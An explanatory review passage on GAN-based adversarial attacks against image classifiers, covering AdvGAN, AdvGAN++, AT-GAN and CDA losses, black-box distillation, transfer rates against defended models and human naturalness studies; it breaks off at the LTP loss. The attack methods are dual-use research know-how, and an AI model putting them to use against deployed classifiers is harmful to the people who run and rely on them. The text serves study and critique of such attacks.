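# Do GAN-generated adversarial images fool other classifiers, and do they look natural? How both claims are tested

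## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an image made or altered so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see the right class. To make many such images, one can train another neural network, called a generator, that outputs a misleading change or a whole misleading image in one pass. Much of this work borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Papers on these generators usually claim both that the images fool classifiers not used in training and that people find the images natural.

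*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator against ResNet-152, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. The generator alters a photograph, and a clipping step then keeps every pixel value within 10 of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. When given the altered photographs, VGG-16, a classifier of a different design that had no role in the training, changed its label on 95.40% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-152 is the surrogate classifier, the one the attacker trains against, and VGG-16 is the victim classifier. Transfer is the success of adversarial examples made on the surrogate at fooling the victim. A person who looks at the altered photograph supposedly sees nothing odd.

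Naseer and colleagues did not test whether people find their images natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, did run such a test for their attack, AdvGAN. Shown pairs of images, people picked the altered one as more realistic about half the time, as they would by guessing. But those images attacked the same classifier that the generator had trained against, and the paper gives no transfer score for them. Each paper has solid evidence for one claim, but the evidence comes from separate sets of images.

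### What a classifier outputs

A classifier computes one raw score for each class (researchers call these scores logits) and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. If $a_k$ is the raw score of class $k$, the probability of class $y$ is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual convention of defining an image's label as the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.48 for "tabby cat" and 0.46 for "lynx". An alteration that moves 0.02 from the cat to the lynx changes the label, even though the probabilities are almost the same as before.

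That would be enough for an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a targeted attacker who succeeds only if a cat is classified as a dog, whereas an untargeted attacker needs any label other than cat. Untargeted attacks are much easier, and the 95.40% above is for an untargeted attack.

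Current transfer tests attack two families of classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others, including distant ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks on four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Naseer and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, so their result provides no evidence about transformers.

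### How a GAN trains, and what attackers change

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with an analogy: the generator is a team of counterfeiters, and the discriminator, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, is the police. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Training alternates between them:

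1. Draw a batch of random inputs and a batch of real images. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the generated ones.
2. Draw fresh random inputs. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output on its images rises.
3. Repeat.

Written as one formula, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

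$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when the generator exactly reproduces the distribution of the real images. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image because it cannot tell real images from generated ones. Real training runs stop short of this optimum. Even if a discriminator does output 1/2 for every image, this shows only that that particular network cannot separate the real images from the generated ones, which is a weaker result than showing that people cannot.

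Adding a classifier turns a GAN into an attack. In AdvGAN, the generator receives a photograph instead of random numbers, and its training rewards it both for getting past the discriminator and for making the classifier give the wrong label. Some attacks in this family have no discriminator that tests for realism. Poursaeed and colleagues tried combining the two rewards, got worse results, and trained only on the reward for fooling the classifier. Naseer and colleagues use the name "discriminator" for the surrogate classifier, which has frozen weights and outputs only class probabilities. It is therefore worth checking what the discriminator does in a paper of this kind, because a limit on how much each pixel can change may be the only part of the training that pushes towards realism.

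### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access they need to the classifier, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the categories. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the classifier's error. A query-based attacker cannot see the classifier's internals but can submit images and see the outputs. The attack is score-based if those outputs include confidence scores and decision-based if they contain only the final label. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

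A transfer attacker uses white-box access to a surrogate model to build adversarial examples, then sends them to the victim. Wang and colleagues count an attack as a transfer attack only if it involves no earlier interaction with the victim. The definition matters because papers call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box". The black-box version of AdvGAN queries the victim during training to build a local copy of it, and Xiao and colleagues state explicitly that it does not depend on transfer. A high black-box score may therefore be no evidence for the first claim.

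The score is the success rate, or fooling rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that a victim classifier mislabels. Papers differ in which images they count. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only those that already fool the surrogate. Each success rate applies to one surrogate and one victim, and swapping their roles can change it. Naseer and colleagues' generator changed VGG-16's label on 95.40% of images when trained against ResNet-152, but changed ResNet-152's label on only 52.64% when trained against VGG-16.

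Some victim classifiers have defences. The most common is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. NIST warns that this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Another defence is to clean each image before classification, for instance by smoothing away fine-grained noise.

### Bounded changes, free changes and images with no original

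A perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an adversarial example and the original image. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered image and $i$ runs over all pixel values. Wang and colleagues follow the common choice of 16/255, about 6% of the full range. Budgets need some care in the reading, since authors switch between a scale of 0 to 1 and a scale of 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues give theirs, in a single sentence, as 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8 for small colour photographs. On a common scale those are about 77/255 and 8/255, so the smaller-looking number is the far larger change.

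A generator that works within a budget always starts from a given image. Poursaeed and colleagues, for example, let the network output any perturbation, shrink it if it exceeds the budget, and add it to the photograph. Other attacks are unrestricted, which means they have no limit on pixel changes. Some still start from a photograph and change it freely, for example by recolouring part of it. Others create the image from random noise, so there is no original.

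In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN that takes a class, such as the digit "3", along with random noise. They then searched over the noise for images that the target classifier got wrong. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image with $o(x) \neq f(x)$, where $o(x)$ is the label that people would give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Bounded adversarial examples are the subset that also lie within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified image from the test set.

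Song and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Of the images they created from noise, 88.8% fooled it. They point out that this does not break the guarantee, which never covered images created from noise.

A photograph of a cat with a small perturbation is still a photograph of a cat, so it keeps its correct label. An image generated from noise has no original to take a label from, so someone has to establish what it shows. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), which trains the GAN itself to produce misclassified images, has to assume that each image shows the class requested from the generator, and then check that assumption separately. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label every image, with the option to click "not a legitimate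 image", and took the majority vote. They also used a second classifier to steer the search towards the intended class, but *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that a correct label from a second classifier does not guarantee that the image looks realistic to people.

### Imperceptible is not the same as natural

"People see nothing odd" can mean two things. An alteration is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered image from its original. An image is natural if people who see it alone take it for an ordinary, unaltered one. Gilmer and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between an "indistinguishable perturbation", which they define by comparison with the starting point, and a "non-suspicious input", which only has to look real. They add that some attackers need neither. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because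 viewers will tolerate it.

An adversarial image can look natural even when the alteration is easy to see. For example, an attacker might change a cream wall in a photograph of a living room to pale green, leave the rest alone, and so change the classifier's label. Many pixel values might move by perhaps 50, about three times the common limit of 16, and anyone comparing the two versions would notice the difference at once. But someone who saw only the altered photograph would have no reason to suspect it, since many walls are green.

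*ColorFool* (2019) builds an attack on this idea. It divides a photograph into regions, treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive to colour, and changes the colours of other regions, such as walls, more freely. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) relies on the fact that a greyscale photograph has many plausible colourings, so an attacker can search among them for one that fools the classifier. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three colour-based attacks and three newer ones in a study with 346 participants, and all six failed to produce images that people accepted as natural.

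In the paper's vocabulary, they failed at "imperceptibility". But Fazlija and colleagues use this word to mean that people who see an image on its own do not perceive it as modified, which is naturalness in the sense above. Their formal definition compares the average "looks modified" rating of altered images with that of untouched images from the same source, and allows a small gap. Using the same source is sensible, because ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, and a modern viewer may find even the untouched ones strange. Imperceptibility therefore does not guarantee naturalness either, because a flawless copy of an odd-looking photograph still looks odd.

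Automatic measures can be divided in a similar way. A full-reference measure compares an altered image with its original, so it is relevant to imperceptibility. It would heavily penalize the green wall, and it can't be computed for an image made from noise, which has no original. A no-reference measure scores the quality of a single image without comparing it to another. A distribution measure compares a set of images with a set of real ones, much as a discriminator does, and may not be very informative about any single image.

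### Why each claim needs its own test

A success rate measures how classifiers respond to the images, not how the images look. The budget doesn't measure this either, because it limits the size of a change regardless of whether anyone notices it. A larger budget can raise the success rate, but larger changes are, other things being equal, easier to see. With one generator, which Naseer and colleagues trained on paintings against a classifier of chest X-rays, the fooling rate on the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 rose from 47% at a budget of 10 to 67% at 16 and 87% at 32. An author could therefore report transfer at 32 and show people images made at 10, and both results would be true even though no single set of images had achieved both. To test the two claims together, the victim classifiers and the people have to get the same images.

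## How AdvGAN trains a generator to fool a classifier

Several later attacks followed AdvGAN's design, but researchers had already trained networks to output perturbations. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had trained one in 2017, and that Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan had used a GAN to disguise malware. For image attacks, AdvGAN's main addition was the discriminator, which is meant to keep the altered images looking real.

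### The three losses

AdvGAN uses three networks: a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and the classifier under attack, $f$, whose weights stay fixed. The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The altered image $x + G(x)$ goes to the discriminator and the classifier. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a weighted sum of three losses, which are numbers that grow as the generator does worse.

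The fooling loss measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \ell_f(x + G(x), t).$$

For $\ell_f$, Xiao and colleagues subtract the score of $t$ from the highest score of any other class and replace negative results with zero. Suppose the attacker wants an altered "7" to be classified as "3", and the image scores 9 for "7" and 4 for "3", so the loss is 5. The loss falls to zero once the two scores are equal, and making the classifier more confident in "3" doesn't reduce it further. That is enough if the attacker only needs to fool this classifier, but another classifier's boundary between 7s and 3s will be in a slightly different place, so an image that has barely crossed the first boundary may not cross the second.

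The GAN loss is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of images made from random numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x))).$$

(In their experiments Xiao and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, because this makes training more stable.)

The hinge loss limits the overall size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

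Here $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $c$ is a limit that the attacker chooses. A perturbation with a norm below $c$ adds nothing to the loss. The perturbation budget is a separate limit that applies to each pixel value, so a perturbation can satisfy one limit and violate the other. For example, a large change to a few pixels may exceed the budget while the norm stays below $c$. Xiao and colleagues also apply a perturbation budget when they compare attacks.

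The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{hinge}.$$

Training adjusts the generator to lower this sum and the discriminator to raise it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much realism and a small perturbation count relative to fooling the classifier. The paper does not give their values, which matter because the discriminator would barely affect the generator if $\alpha$ were close to zero.

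In the usual alternating order, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images (128 in these experiments), run each through the generator, and add the resulting perturbation to the image.
2. Train the discriminator on the originals and the altered images, as in an ordinary GAN.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed, pass the altered images through it and through the classifier, and compute the three losses.
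4. Work backwards through both networks to find how each pixel of the altered images affects the total loss, and from there how each weight of the generator affects it. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce the loss.

The fourth step requires the classifier's parameters, so training needs white-box access. After training, the attacker can alter new images without access to the classifier, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". The trained generator alters 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, whereas an attack that runs a separate optimization for each image takes more than three hours.

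With white-box access, AdvGAN's targeted attacks had success rates between 97.1% and 98.3% on three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the success rate was 94.7% against a ResNet-32 and 99.3% against a Wide ResNet-34. *AI-GAN* (2020) describes a variant in which a single generator can target different classes. Its average success rates on the same two designs were 95.39% and 95.84%, also with white-box access.

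### How much the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues trained their MNIST generator with three versions of the loss and compared the success rates under the same perturbation limit, 0.3 of the pixel range (about 77/255).

| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fooling loss plus a plain penalty on perturbation size | 86.2% |
| Fooling loss plus hinge loss | 91.1% |
| Fooling loss, hinge loss and GAN loss | 98.3% |

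The first improvement is easy to explain. A plain penalty pulls the perturbation towards zero even when it is already small, while the hinge loss allows perturbations up to size $c$ without penalty. The second is more surprising, because the GAN loss gives the generator another task besides fooling the classifier, which could lower the success rate. Poursaeed and colleagues did get worse results when they combined the two rewards. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's images succeed because they are closer to real ones, but they don't test this. They also report only one figure per version, with no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 7-point gain would remain with a different random start or a different choice of weights.

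Even taken at face value, the comparison covers only success rates. Nobody rated the images from the three generators, so we can't tell from the 98.3% whether the discriminator made the digits look more natural. A budget of 77/255 allows easily visible changes, and Xiao and colleagues note that the perturbation in their black-box digits somewhat highlights the original strokes. The study with human raters used only images from the complete method, so it doesn't show the discriminator's effect either. Testing its effect on naturalness would require training one generator with the discriminator and another without it, matching their budgets and success rates, and showing people both sets of images.

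### The black-box version learns from the victim's answers

When attackers can't inspect the classifier they want to fool, they can train a copy of it, a step called distillation, and attack the copy. Xiao and colleagues try distillation in two ways.

In static distillation, the attacker makes the copy only once. The attacker sends the victim ordinary images from outside the victim's training data, records the outputs, and trains a local network to reproduce them. The generator then trains against this copy exactly as in the white-box setting. Because the copy was trained only on ordinary images, its outputs on adversarial images may be completely different from the victim's. The generator will exploit the copy's weaknesses whether or not the victim shares them.

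Dynamic distillation keeps updating the copy, in two alternating steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
2. Send the generator's new adversarial images to the victim, and retrain the copy to match the victim's outputs on these as well as on ordinary images.

If an adversarial image fools the copy but not the victim, the second step corrects the copy, and the generator has to find something else. What remains after many rounds is mostly what fools both. Xiao and colleagues report these success rates:

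| Victim | White-box access | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The victim labelled the attacker's own adversarial images over repeated rounds, so the last column doesn't measure transfer. The paper doesn't report the number of queries, so it's unclear how practical the attack would be against a service that limits or charges for them.

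The static column is closer to a transfer test, because the victim receives no adversarial images until the end. It still isn't a clean transfer test, because the attacker queries the victim to build the copy. Those queries should make the attack easier than with an independently trained surrogate, yet it works on only 10.3% and 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images. However, the attacks are targeted, and an untargeted attack would presumably have scored higher.

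In the three MNIST rows, static distillation works best by a wide margin against model C, which has the same architecture as the local copy. The shared architecture is probably part of the reason, though three victims are too few to be sure. Testing an attack only on victims that resemble its surrogate would overstate how well it works.

### Low success against adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. (The name is unfortunate. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out, adversarial training as a defence has nothing to do with the contest between the two networks of a GAN.) They used three forms of it:

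- standard adversarial training, on examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once in the direction that increases the classifier's error;
- ensemble adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples made on other classifiers;
- iterative adversarial training, on examples that take many small steps instead of one.

Under defences, AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST, and to between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. The paper's claim of high success under defences is based on AdvGAN still beating both FGSM and the slow optimization attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons. These results show that its success rate was usually higher than the alternatives, but not that it was high.

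The attacker doesn't know about the defence, so the generator trains against the undefended classifier. Its images are then tested on a defended version with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues list this under semi-whitebox attacks. But the defended classifier wasn't used to train the generator, so by the usual definition this is a transfer test, and the most direct one in the paper. The images transferred poorly to the defended classifier, even though the two classifiers shared an architecture.

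A second set of defence results compares black-box attacks. AdvGAN scored 10.3% to 12.2% on MNIST, against 2.4% to 3.5% for the other two attacks. Some of this lead must come from extra information, because AdvGAN's generator trained on a distilled copy of the black-box model, while the other attacks used images made on a different classifier with no queries. The lead is small on CIFAR-10, where AdvGAN reached 24.28% and FGSM 22.96% under iterative adversarial training.

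The paper's abstract also reports first place in a public black-box contest on MNIST "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the accuracy of the contest's defended classifier under attack, not the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the attacker. AdvGAN's images fooled the classifier about 7% of the time, including any digits it would have got wrong anyway. With white-box access, the classifier's accuracy fell to 88.93%, which means it was fooled about 11% of the time.

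### AdvGAN++ starts from the classifier's own features

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator features from the classifier instead of the image itself. Features are the increasingly abstract sets of numbers that a classifier's layers compute from an image. The generator takes the features from the last convolutional layer, along with a list of random numbers, and outputs a whole adversarial image instead of a perturbation. Mangla and colleagues expected these features to be a better starting point than raw pixels because earlier work had found the features especially vulnerable to attack. The generator can also be smaller, because the classifier has already condensed the image.

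The loss again has three parts, and the GAN loss is the same as before. The fooling loss is now the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, which training pushes down, so the attack is untargeted. The third part penalizes any distance between the adversarial image and the original, whereas AdvGAN's hinge loss penalizes only distance above a threshold. The attacker loses the semi-whitebox advantage, because every new input image has to go through the classifier's layers before the generator can use it.

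Mangla and colleagues report success rates of 98.4% on MNIST and of 97.2% and 99.92% on CIFAR-10, against 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. The comparison has two problems:

- The AdvGAN figures come from targeted attacks, which are harder, so AdvGAN++ could come out ahead without being a better method.
- The 97.9% belongs to a different MNIST classifier. For the one that Mangla and colleagues attacked, AdvGAN's own figure is 98.3%, which shrinks the gain to a tenth of a point.

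AdvGAN++ scored between 20.02% and 43.2% against adversarially trained classifiers. The table seems to swap AdvGAN's results for ensemble and iterative training, but AdvGAN++ still scores higher than AdvGAN when they are switched back.

Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Mangla and colleagues tested transfer between undefended classifiers without querying the victim. On MNIST, 20.24% of the images made on one small network fooled another. On CIFAR-10, 48.22% of the images made on ResNet-32 fooled Wide ResNet-34, and 89.4% of those made on Wide ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-32. The paper calls the images "significantly transferable", which fits the 89.4% result much better than the 20.24% one. Both CIFAR-10 networks belong to the same family, so even the 89.4% result is weak evidence that the images would fool a classifier of a different design.

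A bigger problem is that the paper defines a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ but never gives its value, and it doesn't report the weight on the distance penalty either. Larger changes generally transfer better, so the 89.4% score, obtained with changes of unknown size, can't be compared with a score at 16/255. The only evidence that the images look natural is a few samples and the claim that they look realistic.

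### Searching a GAN for images that the classifier gets wrong

The generators so far all start from a photograph. Song and colleagues instead search the random inputs of a GAN, and they leave its training entirely ordinary. Call their generator $g(z, y)$, where $z$ is the list of random numbers and $y$ the requested class. A second classifier $c$, trained alongside the generator, checks that the images match that class. Let $y_s$ be the class the image should show and $y_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants. From a random starting list, the search adjusts $z$ to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

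1. $-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$, which falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong label.
2. The average amount by which the numbers in $z$ have moved beyond a small allowance from their starting values. This keeps the search near its starting point, because otherwise it might end at the same image every time.
3. $-\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$, which falls as the second classifier becomes more confident in the intended class.

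The third term is meant to stop the search from drawing an actual 8, which is the easiest way to get a "3" labelled as an 8. Song and colleagues hope that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the victim, so that an image which satisfies both terms really is a 3 that the victim gets wrong. Nothing guarantees this, so the crowd workers' vote matters. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

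Because people vote on the images, the success rate here is the share that they assigned to the intended class. In the test against two victim classifiers with mathematical guarantees, the researchers kept only images that the victim had already mislabelled, 1,000 for each digit. The success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%, so more than one image in ten failed the vote despite the second classifier. For the digit 1, people accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. A paper that relied on the second classifier alone would have counted the rejected images as successes.

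An image can belong to the right class and still look artificial, so Song and colleagues tested realism separately. They paired each generated image with a real digit and asked people which was synthetic. People picked correctly 76.8% of the time for one victim classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes pixels in many small steps. They raised the limit on how much each pixel could change until PGD's success rate was about the same as that of the generated images. At the resulting limits of 0.31 and 0.2 of the pixel range, people spotted the altered digits 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. Matching the success rates is good design because neither attack can look more natural simply by being weaker. The generated digits were harder to spot than the PGD digits, but people could still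 tell them from real ones in most cases.

Transfer was modest. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on images made against an adversarially trained classifier, using only images that people had accepted as the intended digit. The highest error rate was 22.9%, for one of the classifiers with guarantees, and the three without guarantees mislabelled between 4.9% and 7.3%. A second version of the attack also adds pixel noise of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, which the search adjusts along with $z$. With this noise, the highest rate rose to 37.0%, and the three without guarantees mislabelled between 15.1% and 26.2%. Most of the gain in transfer therefore came from a large, ordinary perturbation. The realism test above used images without this noise.

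### Retraining the GAN to produce only adversarial images

The search has to run again for every image. *AT-GAN* avoids this by building the attack into the generator's weights, in two stages. The first trains an ordinary GAN that takes random numbers and a class, much like the one that Song and colleagues used. The second makes a copy of its generator and retrains the copy with two losses. One rewards the copy for images that the victim labels as $y_t$. The other penalizes the distance between the copy's image and the image that the original generator makes from the same random numbers and class:

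$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_z \, \| G_{original}(z, y) + \rho - G_{attack}(z, y) \|_2,$$

where $\rho$ is a small amount of random noise. The second stage has no discriminator. Realism depends on the original generator being good and on the copy staying close to it. After retraining, the copy produces 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for the search.

With white-box access, AT-GAN's success rate on MNIST was between 90.0% and 99.9%, even against adversarially trained classifiers. These classifiers had learned to resist small changes to real digits, which is not how AT-GAN makes its images. AT-GAN's generator also trained against the defended classifier itself, unlike AdvGAN's in its defence tests, so their success rates against defended classifiers aren't comparable.

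The evidence that each image still shows its intended class is thinner than in Song and colleagues' work. *AT-GAN* has no vote by outside raters. It offers three substitutes:

- The first is the distance loss: if the original generator draws a 3 and the copy stays close, the copy should draw a 3 too. An accompanying proof says that the copy's images follow nearly the same distribution as the original's when the distance is close to zero. It doesn't say how far the trained copy actually strays, and the copy has to stray somewhat in order to fool anything.
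- The second is a two-dimensional map of 5,000 real and 5,000 adversarial images, in which images of the same class cluster together. This is encouraging, but a map of clusters can't confirm the label of any particular image.
- The third is inspection by the researchers, who mark some of their own sample images as unrealistic.

So an unknown share of the 90.0% to 99.9% may be images that no longer show the requested class, and the victim classifier's answers on those images would not be errors. The digit 1 in Song and colleagues' results shows how large that share can be for a single class. A vote on a random sample of the images would have settled the question with little effort.

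The same caveat applies to AT-GAN's transfer scores. Images made on one MNIST classifier fooled another, undefended one 65.3% of the time, compared with 23.8% for the search method and 97.5% for PGD. Against adversarially trained versions of the same victim, AT-GAN's rate fell to between 17.2% and 27.9%, while PGD's was at most 6.5%. The paper suggests that less realistic images may transfer better, which could explain PGD's lead on the undefended victim, but it doesn't test the idea. The losses of AdvGAN, AdvGAN++ and AT-GAN don't reward fooling any classifier other than the one used in training. Later methods such as GE-AdvGAN change the training to improve transfer.

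## Training losses meant to fool unseen classifiers

Most later methods keep a single surrogate and change what the generator learns from it, in the hope that images that fool the surrogate will also fool other classifiers.

### Why a generator overfits to its surrogate

GAP, the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, trains on the surrogate's final output alone. Let $\hat{x}$ be the altered image and $p_y(\hat{x})$ the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct class. The cross-entropy $H = -\log p_y(\hat{x})$ is close to zero when the surrogate is confident in the correct class, and it grows as that confidence falls. For an untargeted attack, GAP trains the generator to minimize

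$$\mathcal{L}_{GAP} = -\log H.$$

A targeted attack minimizes $\log H$ instead, with the target class in place of the correct one.

This loss rewards any perturbation that lowers $p_y$, including those that work only on this surrogate. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) compares three losses by training a generator with each against SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. The losses were GAP's, that of Naseer and colleagues' cross-domain attack (CDA), and the paper's own (LTP). All three generators fooled SqueezeNet on at least 99.7% of images at a budget of 10, but their average rates on four other classifiers were 62.6% for GAP, 66.3% for CDA and 83.0% for LTP.

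Nakka and Salzmann explain this by what the layers of a convolutional network detect. The first layers respond to colours and edges, the middle ones to textures, and the last ones to whole objects, in ways that depend on the architecture and the task. Two classifiers may detect much the same textures but combine them differently to tell a tabby from a lynx. A generator trained on one classifier's output can exploit how that classifier combines textures, but this is of little use against another classifier. Part of the evidence is visual. The patterns that most strongly activate the middle filters look alike across several networks, while those for filters near the output look less alike.

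One remedy is to use more surrogates. Poursaeed and colleagues add up the fooling losses for several classifiers, with larger weights for those that are harder to fool:

$$\mathcal{L}_{multi} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \dots + \lambda_m \mathcal{L}_m.$$

A generator trained against several surrogate classifiers gains less from a weakness that only one of them has. But training takes more compute, and comparing this generator with one trained on a single surrogate isn't a fair test of their losses, because the number of surrogates also differs.

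### CDA scores the change from the clean image

CDA keeps the surrogate's output but compares it with the output for the unaltered image. Let $a_k$ be the raw score of class $k$ for the clean image and $a'_k$ the score for the altered one. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the altered scores, while the relativistic loss in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* uses the differences:

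$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{RCE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

The generator is trying to make the loss large in both cases.

Two classes are enough to see the difference. Call the correct class "cat" and the other "dog". Let $m$ be the cat score minus the dog score on the clean photograph, and $m'$ the same margin after the attack. The losses simplify to

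$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = \log(1 + e^{-m'}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{RCE} = \log(1 + e^{m - m'}).$$

Cross-entropy depends on where the altered photograph lies relative to the boundary between cats and dogs, at $m' = 0$, while the relativistic loss depends on how far the margin has fallen from its clean value.

Suppose the clean photograph scores 5 for cat and 1 for dog, so $m = 4$. The table gives the strength of the training signal, meaning how fast each loss improves for the attacker as the cat score falls. It includes GAP's loss because the logarithm in that loss affects this strength.

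| Scores after the attack (cat, dog) | Cross-entropy | GAP | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 (no change yet) | 0.018 | 0.991 | 0.500 |
| 3, 3 (tie) | 0.500 | 0.721 | 0.982 |
| 2, 4 (now "dog") | 0.881 | 0.414 | 0.998 |

The generator learns from many photographs at once, so the proportions within a column matter most. With plain cross-entropy, a photograph that already fools the surrogate counts about 49 times as much as one that the surrogate classifies confidently and the generator hasn't changed yet. GAP's logarithm reverses this order and puts the most weight on photographs that don't yet fool the surrogate. With the relativistic loss, a photograph that already fools the surrogate counts only twice as much, so the generator starts learning from the confidently classified ones early. This loss also keeps pushing after the label has changed, which may help with transfer because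 another classifier's boundary may be further away.

When there are only two classes, all three losses push the cat score down and the dog score up. With more classes, the relativistic loss also changes how that push is divided among the wrong classes.

Two statements in the CDA paper need correcting:

- It says the method also makes the surrogate keep high confidence on clean images. The surrogate's weights are frozen, so training the generator can't affect its clean scores. For the same reason, the extra clean-image term in CDA's targeted loss is a constant, and what remains is ordinary cross-entropy.
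- It says the relativistic signal is also stronger on images that the surrogate already got wrong. In the two-class case, this fails if $y$ is the true label. With clean scores of 1 for the true class and 3 for the other, the initial signal is 0.881 for cross-entropy and 0.500 for the relativistic loss. The claim does hold if $y$ is the surrogate's own label for the clean image, which the method allows.

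The training images can come from any source because the surrogate can supply their labels. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152 and tested them on ImageNet photographs. With plain cross-entropy, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 79.21%. The relativistic loss raised it to 86.95%, and raised the rates on three other classifiers by between 7 and 9 points. They credit this loss with producing perturbations that work across types of image, but most of that ability must come from something else, since the rate was already high with cross-entropy.

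Nakka and Salzmann trained on ImageNet with five different surrogates and found that CDA's average transfer rate was 76.5%, only 3 points above GAP's 73.5%. This may be because the logarithm in GAP's loss already fixes the weak training signal from photographs that the classifier labels confidently.

### LTP and BIA disrupt features inside the surrogate

If the last layers cause the overfitting, the loss can stop before them. LTP runs the clean and altered images through the surrogate up to a middle layer $\ell$ and maximizes the squared distance between the two sets of features:

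$$\mathcal{L}_{LTP} = \| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(\hat{x}) \|^2.$$

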